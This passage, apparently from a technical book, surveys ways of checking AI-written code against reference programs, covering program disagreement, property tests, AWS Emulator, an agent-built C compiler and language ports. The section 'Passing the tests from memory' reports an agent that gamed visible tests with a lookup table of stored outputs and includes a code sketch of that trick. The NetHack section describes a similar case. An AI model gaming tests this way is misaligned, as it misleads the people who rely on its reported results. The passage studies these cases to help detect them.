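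The researchers write that the assumption holds for the vast majority of tasks, but their own figures show that the larger group often held a clear majority of the candidate programs even when the chosen program was wrong. On the 511 older tasks, the program chosen for GPT-4.1 nano was wrong on about 233. The larger group contained fewer than 60% of the programs on only 22 tasks, so on at least 211 of the 233 failures, the chosen program came from a group with 60% or more of the candidates.

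The majority didn't necessarily share one mistake on all those tasks. DiffCodeGen always divides differing programs into two groups, so one unusual program can leave 17 others in the same group even if they disagree among themselves. Some groups may also have contained a correct program that the method did not choose. A developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore check how often the programs gave the same output as well as the size of the group.

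### Estimating errors from disagreement

Disagreement can also show how often a model's programs are wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use two quantities. The error E is the chance that a program the model writes for a task gives a wrong output on a random input. The incoherence I is the chance that two separately generated programs give different outputs on a random input. The researchers prove that:

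I ≤ 2E, so E ≥ I/2

Two correct programs give the same output, so two programs can differ only if at least one is wrong. Each is wrong with probability E, so the probability that they differ is at most 2E.

The true error is 10% in all three rows of the table above. The disagreement rates of 18%, 10% and 0% show that it is at least 9%, 5% and 0%, respectively. This bound is nearly exact when the errors are independent and uninformative when the versions fail together. It doesn't limit how high the error could be.

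To measure how often this matters, the researchers had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus. For each task, a fuzzer produced 1,000 inputs by altering the ones that came with the task, and the researchers compared two randomly chosen programs on each input. They also ran the programs against the collection's own solution to see which errors the comparison had missed.

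| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 426 | 164 |
| Average error over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Share of tasks with errors on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Comparing programs exposed an error on about two-thirds of the tasks that had one. On the other third, the programs always agreed, even though at least some outputs were wrong. Agreement was still useful evidence, because the average error was lower on tasks with no disagreement. But on MBPP the average error fell only from 30% to 19%, so a developer who trusted every unanimous result would have accepted many wrong ones.

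Some of these errors may not be real. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a task's description can be ambiguous or its official solution wrong. Ten programs that agree on a sensible reading of an ambiguous task would count as wrong if the official solution followed a different reading.

The researchers report no false alarms, and their proof rules them out when each task has one correct output for every input. If a request leaves some behaviour unspecified, two acceptable programs may give different outputs.

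More capable models did not have noticeably fewer errors shared between their code and their references. The comparison exposed errors on 69% of the affected MBPP tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and on 70% for Ministral 8B, a much smaller model. The models are from mid-2025 or earlier and the problems are short, so the rates may differ for current assistants and larger programs.

With GPT-4o, the researchers varied the number of programs for each task:

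| Programs per task | Tasks with errors exposed, MBPP | Tasks with errors exposed, HumanEval | Cost for all MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | $8.81 |
| 25 | 77% | 83% | $22.03 |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | $43.95 |

Even one extra program exposed errors on a third or more of the affected tasks. Ten programs cost about two cents per MBPP task, and the benefit of adding more soon declined. Adding inputs helped less than adding programs. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of MBPP tasks with exposed errors from 68% to 74%.

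Making the model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, which controls how often it chooses less likely words, had a larger effect. Increasing the temperature from 0.2 to 1 raised the share on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Part of this gain may come from additional errors that appear only at the higher temperature, since those are the least likely to be shared.

If the programs never disagree, the developer can still put an upper bound on the disagreement rate, as with the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that two programs disagree on no more than 1% of inputs, she needs 299 comparisons without a difference. Strictly, each comparison needs two new programs, so she needs 598 in total. Valentin and colleagues reused the same ten programs to save money, which makes the estimate less reliable. Even with 598 programs, the result would bound only how often the programs disagree, not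 how often they are wrong.

A model's incoherence can also help someone choose between models. When the researchers ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement, the order closely matched a ranking by how many tasks showed errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. This works because a ranking depends only on the relative number of errors, and disagreement failed to reveal a similar share of each model's errors. Incoherence is much less useful for checking whether a particular program is right.

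### Properties instead of expected outputs

A model that writes an ordinary test has to predict the output for a particular input. This can be as hard as writing the program, unless the model has memorized the answer from its training data. When Liu and colleagues asked a model directly for test inputs and expected outputs on complex problems, the precision was 6.3%, so most of the bugs the tests seemed to reveal were false alarms.

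*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, which Lehan He and colleagues published in June 2025, argues that properties are often easier to get right. Suppose a function has to list the prime factors of a number. To predict the result for 8,633, the model must work out that it is 89 × 97. A property only has to describe what any correct answer looks like:

```python
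from math import prod
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(2, 10**6))
def test_factors(n):
    factors = prime_factors(n)
    assert prod(factors) == n
    assert all(is_prime(p) for p in factors)
```

The test multiplies the factors together and checks that each is prime. It doesn't have to find any factors, so a mistake in the search for them is unlikely to appear in the test as well. `is_prime` can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to check.

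In their system, one agent writes the program while another writes properties and tests the program against them. The second agent describes any failures to the first, which revises the code. The system solved between 23.1% and 37.3% more tasks than methods based on ordinary tests. These are relative gains, so if a method based on ordinary tests solved 40% of tasks, the system would solve between 49% and 55%.

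Yossi Kreinin, commenting on Luu's experiment, gave another reason to prefer generated inputs. They require the tester to write code that recognises a correct answer, and therefore to think about what correct means. With a fixed input, the tester can just run the code under test and record its output as the expected one.

But a model can misunderstand the request itself, and then the properties it writes may contain the same error. Suppose the developer wants repeated factors listed separately, so that 12 gives 2, 2 and 3. A model that overlooks this may write a function that returns 2 and 3. If it also writes the properties, it may require only that each factor is prime and divides the number. The wrong function passes that test, but it would fail the test above because 2 × 3 is not 12.

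In October 2025, Hidetake Tanaka and colleagues published a comparison of property-based tests and tests with fixed examples. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds for 16 HumanEval problems for which the standard solution failed on a larger set of tests. Each kind found the bug in 11 of the 16 problems. Together they found 13 bugs, because each kind found two that the other missed.

The properties were therefore no better overall at finding these bugs, though they found different ones. They did well at exploring many inputs and exposing slow code, while the fixed examples did well on specific boundary values. With only 16 problems, the true detection rate for either kind could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%, so the two could still differ substantially.

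Properties seem to make it easier for a model to state what is correct, but the model still has to choose inputs that could reveal a mistake, which may be why properties help less than expected. PBT-Bench's property-based prompt shifted the main cause of missed bugs from wrong expected results to badly chosen inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol also had trouble choosing inputs when it used QuickCheck in Luu's experiment.

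The best time to write a test's properties may also differ from the best time to choose its inputs. A model that writes properties after seeing the code may copy the code's mistakes. But Kreinin points out that someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which cases will be hard. A developer can try to avoid both problems by having the assistant write the properties from her request alone, in a new conversation, and then letting it read the code to choose the inputs.

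## AWS Emulator and the live service as reference

In November 2026, Amazon released AWS Emulator, a large program that imitates Amazon Web Services (AWS). Other companies' programs call these cloud services over the internet, for instance to store a file or pass a message. AI agents had written the emulator and its tests, and no engineer had reviewed the emulator. The agents could easily have made the same mistake in both, so each test first had to pass on the real AWS.

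Testing a program on AWS requires an account and can cost money. The emulator runs on the developer's machine and needs no account. The program sends the emulator the same requests it would send to AWS.

### From a weekend experiment to a product

In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) traces the idea to an Anthropic experiment in which Nicholas Carlini had AI agents write a C compiler. Goldberg, an engineer at AWS, thought agents could build a faithful program if they had a clear specification and a reference implementation. AWS's public API models, which describe each service's operations and their inputs, outputs and errors, could be the specification, and the live service could be the reference.

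He gave Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, a prompt with three steps:

1. Write tests that use AWS's command-line tool.
2. Correct the tests until they pass on the real AWS.
3. Build an imitation, running in memory, that passes the same tests.

After 15 minutes, Kiro returned a passable imitation of Simple Queue Service (SQS), which holds messages from one program until another collects them. Goldberg refined the prompt, and Kiro emulated the rest of AWS over a weekend. The result had gaps, but his team began testing its own software with it that Monday.

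Making a product customers could rely on took longer, mainly because the team had to build checks on the agents' work. The emulator now covers more than 200 services. Goldberg writes that his team "hasn't written or reviewed any of the code".

### One queue and three teams of agents

Help Net Security's *AWS Emulator* describes three teams of agents. The first writes tests and confirms them on AWS, the second runs them on the emulator and reports the differences, and the third fixes the emulator.

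Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, gives an example of a behaviour they test. When a program receives a message from SQS, the message stays in the queue but is hidden from other readers for a period called the visibility timeout. If the program crashes before it deletes the message, another program can then pick it up. A simplified test, written here for illustration, could look like this:

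```python
import boto3

def test_message_is_hidden(endpoint):
    sqs = boto3.client("sqs", endpoint_url=endpoint)
    queue = sqs.create_queue(
        QueueName="orders",
        Attributes={"VisibilityTimeout": "10"})["QueueUrl"]
    sqs.send_message(QueueUrl=queue, MessageBody="hello")

    first = sqs.receive_message(QueueUrl=queue, WaitTimeSeconds=5)
    second = sqs.receive_message(QueueUrl=queue, WaitTimeSeconds=5)
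    third = sqs.receive_message(QueueUrl=queue, WaitTimeSeconds=10)
    sqs.delete_queue(QueueUrl=queue)

    assert "Messages" in first
    assert "Messages" not in second
    assert "Messages" in third
```

`boto3` is AWS's Python library. The `endpoint` is the address that receives the requests, and changing it lets the same test run on AWS or on the emulator. The first request gets the message. The second waits five seconds and gets nothing, because the message is hidden for ten seconds. The third waits until the message reappears.

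Suppose the agent that writes the test wrongly believes that receiving a message removes it from the queue. Its test would expect the third request to get nothing. On AWS the message comes back, so the test fails and the agent has to correct the test. Without the check against AWS, another agent with the same belief might build an emulator that removes the message. The wrong test would then pass, and the emulator would mislead developers who used it.

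The second team runs the corrected test on the emulator. Suppose the emulator ignores the visibility timeout, so the second request also gets the message. The test fails, and an agent reports the failure. A test that changes a message's timeout would probably fail too, and the agent would group the two failures because they seem to have the same cause.

An agent in the third team then takes on this one problem. It might change the emulator to store when each message becomes visible again. Before the change enters the main code, it has to pass build checks and reviews by other agents for coding standards, security and fidelity to AWS. If it fails any of these, it goes back for revision. AWS says hundreds of agents work on the code at once and fix thousands of issues a day.

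The reviewing agents may have the same misconceptions as the agent that wrote the fix. The tests are better evidence because their expected results have to match what AWS does. Where no test covers a behaviour, the emulator depends on what the agents inferred from the API models or already believed about AWS.

### Wrong tests that still pass on AWS

An agent that has to correct a test until it passes can also make it pass by weakening it. In the queue example, it could delete the line about the second request. The test would still pass on AWS, but it would no longer check whether the message is hidden. Running each new test on a version of the emulator that lacks the feature would catch some of these, because a test that passes there doesn't check the feature.

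A test can also make something AWS usually does look like something it always does. A standard SQS queue usually delivers messages in the order they arrived, but AWS doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a test sends two messages and expects them back in order, and AWS reverses them 5% of the time. The test has a 95% chance of passing once and a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

The agents would then build an emulator that always delivers messages in order. A program that depends on the order would pass every local test and occasionally fail on AWS. Standard queues may also deliver a message twice, so an emulator that never does this would hide bugs in programs that can't handle duplicates. A developer can learn about both possibilities from the documentation, even if neither occurs in a test on AWS.

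### Comparing responses that are never identical

The queue test checks only whether a message arrived. A test can instead record the whole response from AWS and compare the emulator's response with it. This can reveal differences that nobody thought to check for, but even two correct responses are rarely identical. For example, AWS gives every message a new identifier. The tester therefore has to normalise the responses by removing the differences that don't matter before comparing them.

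| Part of the response | How to compare it |
|---|---|
| Text of the message | Exactly |
| Hash of the text | Exactly, because the same text always gives the same hash |
| Message identifier | Replace it with a label, such as `id-1` |
| Receipt handle, a code that the program needs to delete the message | Check that it deletes the message |
| Time at which the message was sent | Check that it falls within the test, allowing for small clock differences |
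| Account number in the queue's address | Replace it with a fixed number |
| Order of several messages | Ignore it, unless the queue guarantees the order |

Deleting all the identifiers would be simpler than replacing them, but it would hide some bugs. If the emulator gave every message the same identifier, the comparison would show no difference. Labels keep the information about which identifiers are equal:

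```python
def normalise(messages, labels, ordered=False):
    result = []
    for m in messages:
        label = labels.setdefault(m["MessageId"], f"id-{len(labels) + 1}")
        result.append((m["Body"], label))
    return result if ordered else sorted(result)
```

SQS returns an identifier when a program sends a message and returns the same one when a program receives it. The test adds each identifier to `labels` as it sends the messages, so the first message's identifier becomes `id-1` and the second's becomes `id-2`. If AWS returns the messages "a" and "b", the normalised result is ("a", `id-1`) and ("b", `id-2`). A faulty emulator that reused one identifier would give `id-1` for both messages, and the comparison would fail.

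The function sorts the messages unless the test sets `ordered` to true. SQS also offers FIFO (first in, first out) queues, which guarantee order, and sorting their messages would hide a violation of that guarantee. Normalisation should therefore remove all the differences that the service's guarantees allow, to avoid false alarms, but no others, so that the test still catches errors.

A test that deletes every timestamp won't detect an emulator that reports a date in 1970 instead of the current time. A test of the visibility timeout has to measure how long the message stays hidden, allowing for network delays.

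### When the recorded behaviour goes out of date

A developer can keep one version of NumPy for years but can't do this with a cloud service, because the provider changes it for everyone. AWS Emulator's collection contains tens of thousands of tests that agents can replay without contacting AWS again. This saves time and money, but each test shows only how AWS behaved when someone last ran it against the live service.

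For example, SQS rejected messages larger than 256 KiB until August 2025, when AWS raised the limit to 1 MiB. Suppose an agent had confirmed a test in July 2025 that sends a 300 KiB message and expects an error. An emulator built to pass this test would still reject the message after the change, so replaying the test against the emulator would never reveal that both were out of date. A developer who relied on the emulator would split up messages that AWS would accept whole.

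Other changes cause the opposite problem. In April 2023, AWS's storage service, S3, began blocking public access to new buckets (its top-level containers for files) by default. A program that creates a bucket and makes a file in it public would still work on an emulator based on recordings from before the change, but it would fail on AWS.

The direct way to find such changes is to rerun the tests on AWS. If 1% of 30,000 tests went out of date each year at an even rate, 300 would be wrong after a year without a rerun. With monthly reruns, about 25 would be wrong just before each rerun.

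An old test may fail on AWS because the service has changed permanently, because it had a temporary fault, or because the test relied on something AWS never guaranteed, such as the order of messages in a standard queue. Storing the date and region of each successful run helps whoever investigates the failure, because it shows when and where the behaviour was last seen.

An old recording may also contain a bug that AWS has since fixed. The emulator should copy a bug for as long as AWS has it, since its purpose is to show developers how their programs will behave on AWS. The live service's current behaviour is therefore correct by definition, which makes it a more trustworthy reference than the compilers McKeeman used, since those could implement C incorrectly.

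### What the fidelity scores measure

AWS publishes fidelity scores with each release of the emulator, including one for each service. *AWS Emulator, hands-on* (patricet, 2026) reports that at launch the emulator passed 56.5% of its own fidelity tests, which reflect AWS's real behaviour, and that five days later it passed 69.4%.

The emulator did better on patricet's small application, passing 66 of 72 checks, or about 92%. An ordinary application probably uses mostly common features, while AWS's tests also cover rare ones. But patricet didn't choose the 72 checks at random, and the emulator could do much worse on another application. It had trouble with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from a written description. The post, labelled "AI-assisted", recommends the emulator for everyday tests but not yet for reproducing a company's whole cloud setup.

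The scores may also understate how many individual requests the emulator handles correctly. Each fidelity test runs a complete scenario and can fail because of one wrong response. If every test made five requests and the emulator handled each request correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, about 70% of the tests would pass (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70).

The emulator's test score can fall even if the emulator gets no worse. If it passes 69 of 100 tests and the agents add 20 tests for features it doesn't have yet, its score drops to 57.5%. The score could also rise because the new tests are easy or because the agents fit the code to the tests they can see. To judge progress, someone would have to run the old and new versions on the same tests, preferably ones the agents had never seen.

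A developer who wants to check one claim needs more detail than an overall score. According to Help Net Security, the project's public repository contains the tests and every issue the agents filed, sorted into fixed and unresolved folders. If she finds a passing test for the behaviour, she has good reason to trust the emulator on that point. If she finds an unresolved issue, she should run the check on AWS. If she finds neither, the emulator's result is fairly weak evidence.

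### Other emulators checked against live services

Alchemy used this method before Amazon did. Its *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (August 2026) described an AWS emulator that has to pass the same tests as Alchemy's tools for setting up cloud resources. When a live test shows that AWS behaves differently from its specification, Alchemy corrects its own copy of the specification. This also helps anyone who builds other software from that copy, whereas correcting a test helps only those who run it.

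Alchemy cites Cloudflare, another cloud provider, as an earlier example. Cloudflare's local simulators for Workers, its service for running customers' code, use `workerd`, the engine that also runs the live service. Code that the simulators share with the live service should behave the same in both. AWS Emulator's agents instead had to imitate AWS using public descriptions and observed behaviour.

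In Project Vera, a research prototype, a language model reads the documentation and describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's possible states and the requests that move it between them. A queue, for instance, might have two states, existing and not existing, and a program could send messages to it only while it exists. The system then makes the same requests to the emulator and to the real cloud. If the responses differ, perhaps because the emulator returns the wrong error code, the system shows the model the difference and the model corrects the emulator.

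This catches mistakes in the documentation and in the model's reading of it, if the requests trigger them. But like AWS's method, it can't correct behaviour that nobody tests on the live service.

### Tests that still have to run on AWS

The emulator doesn't evaluate access policies (the rules for who may use which resource) the way AWS does. A program without permission to read a queue could work on the emulator and fail on AWS. More seriously, a local test might not reveal a policy that accidentally lets outsiders read private files. The emulator is therefore unsuitable for testing security.

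Other limits can also make a local test misleading:

| Limit of the emulator | What a local test could get wrong |
|---|---|
| It does not keep resources separate by region or account | A program creates a queue in Oregon and looks for it in Ireland. The emulator may find it, but AWS would not. |
| AWS checks its behaviour in Oregon, or in Northern Virginia for global services | Creating an S3 bucket that the user already owns succeeds in Northern Virginia but gives an error in Oregon. One recording can't be right for both. |
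| AWS has not tested it under heavy load or over long periods | A program works locally but sends requests faster than AWS allows. |
| It loses all data when it stops | A stored file disappears after a restart, although AWS would have kept it. |

Sivasubramanian describes a similar limit in a simulation he worked on about twenty years ago. It tested Alf, an Amazon service that prevents computers from changing the same thing at once. His team ran the servers in one program with a simulated network, so they could lose messages on purpose and control the order of events, which is hard to do on real servers. Testing this way removed most of the bugs that depend on the order of events, but the team found different problems when they later tested Alf in a real environment.

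## Compilers and ports checked against an established program

An established program on the developer's own machine is a more convenient reference than Amazon's live service, which can change at any time and which testers can observe only by sending requests. The local program stays the same until the developer replaces it, and she can run it on as many inputs as she likes. Programmers have used such references to check a C compiler written by AI agents and to check ports, which are programs rewritten in another language.

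### Locating a fault by mixing two compilers

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes Carlini's February 2026 experiment, which inspired AWS Emulator. Sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

At first, test suites gave the agents hundreds of separate failures, so each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. That was one large task, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

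Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to find the files that Claude's compiler was compiling incorrectly. A C compiler translates each source file separately, and a linker then joins the results, so one program can contain files from two compilers if both follow the same conventions for passing data between functions. Carlini's test system compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in that selection. If it failed, the system recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search.

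Suppose a program has eight files, A to H, and the new compiler mistranslates C and F. Compiling all eight with it shows only that something is wrong. Two agents can each find one of the faults by starting from different selections:

| Agent | Files compiled with the new compiler | Does the program work? | Where there must be a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, E, H | No | A, C, E or H |
| 1 | A, C | No | A or C |
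| 1 | A | Yes | C |
| 2 | B, D, F, G | No | B, D, F or G |
| 2 | B, D | Yes | F or G |
| 2 | F | No | F |

Each build halves the number of suspects, so ten more builds are enough to find a fault among 1,024 files.

The search assumes that a mistranslated file causes a failure by itself. Carlini also found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. This could happen, for instance, if the new compiler's output were so large that the two files together exceeded a limit that neither exceeded alone. If B and G were such a pair, the search would find that B works alone and wrongly identify G as the faulty file. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which resembles the shrinking in McKeeman's system. It switches files back to GCC and undoes any switch that makes the failure disappear. Switching either B or G would do that, so both would stay with the new compiler.

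This method treats GCC's translations as correct and judges the result by whether the whole kernel works. A mistranslation therefore goes undetected if the faulty code never runs during the test.

### What the finished compiler could and couldn't do

The compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. It could also build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini lists several shortcomings:

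- An early step in starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code of no more than 32 KB. The compiler's version was over 60 KB, so it calls GCC for this step.
- Its own assembler and linker, which do the last stages of the work, still had bugs. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- It failed to build some projects.
- Its programs were less efficient than GCC's, even with all its optimisations on and all of GCC's off.

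He tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke something else.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, later reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Simon Willison's post on *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran the compiler on a benchmark that its agents had not used. It passed 97.8% of 46 tests of single features but only 83.3% of 299 more demanding ones, although 150 of the 299 came from the main test suite that the agents had worked with.

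The compiler translated valid programs well, but most of the failures occurred because it also accepted invalid ones. For example, it compiled a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters and another with a `break` statement outside any loop, both of which GCC rejects.

The agents' main test suite checks only that valid programs produce the right output. Linux and PostgreSQL are also valid C, so building them couldn't reveal the problem either. A tester could have found it by taking valid programs, breaking one rule in each and checking whether both compilers rejected the result.

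Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler as 186,000 lines long and built under continuous human supervision, which doesn't match Carlini's account. They may have tested a later version, since Carlini planned to have Claude keep changing the code after he published it.

### Identical output from Ladybird's JavaScript engine

The obvious reference for a port is the program it will replace. The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, wrote its JavaScript engine in C++. Kling, the project's founder, reported in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (February 2026) that he had moved part of the engine to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He directed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks, and he estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand.

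The part Kling ported from C++ to Rust reads JavaScript and turns it into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. He required the Rust version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. Two correct translations can differ in small ways, such as whether they store the result of `a + b` in temporary slot 3 or slot 4. The Rust version assigns these slots the same way the C++ version does, so even these details match.

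This requirement makes the comparison simple because every difference is a mistake in the port. Testers don't have to normalise the outputs first, as they do with recorded cloud responses. The comparison also exposes mistakes that don't affect a program's result. If the port mistranslates a branch that a test program never takes, the program still prints the right answer, but the bytecode differs.

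Kling ran 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript engines, and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He found no regressions. He also browsed the web in a mode that ran both versions on every script and compared their output. The comparison required no expected results, so any page could serve as a test. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default on all platforms the same month.

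### Nineteen regressions in Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, as Node does. In May 2026, its creator moved it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig for about $165,000, mostly running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

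At least two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught many bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked with both versions. Unlike Kling's comparison, the suite checked only behaviour that someone had thought to test. The Linux run included 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

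Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The table shows four of the regressions.

| Zig version | Rust version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An `assert` always runs the code inside it | A `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of release builds | Reloading changed files failed in some React projects |
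| It ignored a leftover byte when reading two-byte characters | It stopped if there was a leftover byte | Reading certain text crashed Bun |
| It replaced colour markers before inserting other text | It replaced them afterwards, which could alter the inserted text | Some package names gained an extra "r" |
| It could store 8.4 million file names | It could store 270,272, because a placeholder number stayed in the code | Some real projects exceeded the limit |

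Tests on a debug build could not have revealed the first bug, because the missing code still ran there. The second appears only if the text starts with a particular two-byte marker and an odd number of bytes follows. Random bytes match such a marker about once in 65,536 tries, so a tester comparing the two versions would need a generator that adds the marker deliberately to find this bug.

### Copying the original's bugs

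The lower limit on file names also exposed a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig version. The code could go one place past the end of a list, but under the old limit this took so many names that it hardly mattered. With the lower limit, real projects could trigger the bug. The Rust version then stopped with an error, while the Zig version for Linux and macOS, which did not check list bounds, would have written outside the list.

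Comparing the two versions can't reveal a shared error like this one. Some developers deliberately copy bugs because other programs may depend on them, a practice called bug-for-bug compatibility. Kling's first priority was to match the C++ version, and correctness came "a close second". Matching first also makes mistakes easier to find. If someone fixes old bugs during the port, each fix shows up as a difference, and a person has to decide which version is right.

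Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version of Bun that are not in the first Rust version. A tester comparing the two could therefore find far more differences caused by bugs in the Zig reference than by regressions in the Rust port.

The original program's limits can also look like requirements. One of Bun's tests gave it a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and checked that it returned an error instead of crashing. The Rust port used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed even though the port had improved on the original.

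### Passing the tests from memory

An agent that can see a fixed set of tests can pass them without writing the program they are meant to check. Zhao and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and the researchers ran held-out tests that combined them.

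In one run of the C compiler task, an agent using Codex passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It had compiled the visible test programs with GCC, run them and stored their output in a table. In simplified form, its "compiler" worked like this:

```python
ANSWERS = {"5c1e...": "Hello\n", "a93b...": "42\n"}

def compile_c(source):
    output = ANSWERS[hash_of(source)]
    return program_that_prints(output)
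```

The function computes a hash of the source code, looks up the stored output and returns a program that prints it. Adding a space to a test program would change its hash, so the lookup would fail.

The agent had written a real compiler earlier in the same run. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the software that directed the agent kept the version with the best score on the visible tests, which was the table.

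Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. For example, its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The label is too broad for cases like the database. The held-out tests are also harder, so an imperfect program would show a gap even if it wasn't written to game the visible tests. Still, the gap shows how much a visible score can overstate what a program does.

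The widest gaps grew with task size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' own solution, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents used models from early 2026 or before, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may show smaller gaps.

Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, it fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. A larger fixed set of tests can still leave out important cases, and some of its expected results may be wrong, as they were in several benchmarks.

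### A pony fight in NetHack

Memorised behaviour can be harder to spot when it is spread through a large program. *Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) describes a contest to port the game NetHack, which has 442,901 lines of code, from C to JavaScript. The organisers recorded 88 games, published half and kept the rest secret. Each recording contains a fixed series of key presses, and after each one the port has to draw the same screen of text as the original. The recordings cover about 22,000 screens in total. The test system also tracks the port's calls for random numbers.

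In mid-July, an entry called Xeophon led the category for AI agents. Its score was nearly perfect on the public games but much lower on the secret ones. The fourth-place entry, lockwo, scored fewer points than Xeophon but did almost as well on the secret games as on the public ones.

Bau looked at how Lockwo's and Xeophon's code handled a moment in one public game when the player's pony kills a zombie. Both drew the right screens. Lockwo's code rolled the damage, subtracted it from the zombie's hit points and removed the zombie when none were left. Xeophon's code checked for a saddled pony and rolled the same dice, but removed the zombie without using the results.

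| After the fight | Original | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Zombie gone | Zombie gone | Zombie gone |
| Zombie's hit points when removed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pony's maximum hit points | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Xeophon's pony should have grown stronger but didn't, which could change a later fight. Bau found this by reading the code, but Xeophon had about 130,000 lines, too many for anyone to review that closely.

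Owen Lockwood, who built lockwo, had changed the original game to record hidden information, such as each monster's position and hit points, after every key press. His port recorded the same information, and a comparison tool reported the first difference and the C code near it. An agent using this tool couldn't remove the zombie early without causing a visible failure.

Bau credits this tool for lockwo's smaller gap. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two entries, which also differed in other ways. For instance, Lockwood organised his agent's tasks around individual C functions and rejected changes that broke something. His tool can also miss differences in anything he chose not to record.

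### Testing both programs on new inputs

An agent can pass tests with a table of stored answers only if it knows the inputs in advance. A tester who has the original program can generate new inputs after the agent has finished, run both the original and the agent's program on them, and compare the results.

If a NetHack player chose from only ten keys at each of 59 steps, there would be 10⁵⁹ possible games, so a new game would almost never match one the agent had stored.

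If the programs show no difference on independent new inputs, the tester can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on how often they differ. She can't do this with tests the agent saw while writing the code, because it may have fitted the code to them. If she reports a difference to the agent, she needs new inputs after the fix, because the agent may have patched only that case.

In *An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* (2026), Matt Keeter describes having Claude Code port a program that imitates an imaginary computer called Uxn. Claude translated about 2,000 lines of assembly code for one type of processor into code for another. When the port passed his ordinary tests, Keeter had a fuzzer run new Uxn programs on both the port and his existing Rust version. This exposed many more failures, which Claude fixed. Keeter stopped when the fuzzer ran for 60 seconds without finding another. This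 first version cost about $29.

Keeter later introduced a bug himself while tidying the code. One instruction sometimes wrote a zero outside the memory it was supposed to use. The correct location already contained a zero, so the comparison found no difference between the two versions' final states. A separate tool for detecting memory errors caught the bug, but only by luck. The fuzzer then ran for hours without triggering it again.

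Testing on new inputs also can't expose a port that secretly runs the original. A "compiler" that passed every program to GCC would agree with GCC on every input. Carlini's compiler openly calls GCC for one step. A tester can guard against hidden calls by running the port on a machine without the original installed.

### Comparing two versions of the same program

Developers can use the same method when they change a program without porting it. Hillel Wayne, in *Cross-Branch Testing*, suggests it for code whose results are hard to predict and follow no obvious property. The version that is already in use serves as the reference. The version-control tool Git can put a copy of it in a separate folder:

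```
git worktree add ref deploy
```

Here `deploy` is the name of the version in use and `ref` is the new folder. A Hypothesis test can then compare the two:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
import ref.orders as old
import orders as new

@given(st.integers(), st.integers(), st.integers())
def test_same_result(x, y, z):
    assert old.f(x, y, z) == new.f(x, y, z)
```

Wayne tried this on an artificial function with a small change that altered about 1% of its results. Hypothesis found a difference for the inputs 5, 6 and 5. With independent inputs, 100 tests would miss such a change about 37% of the time.

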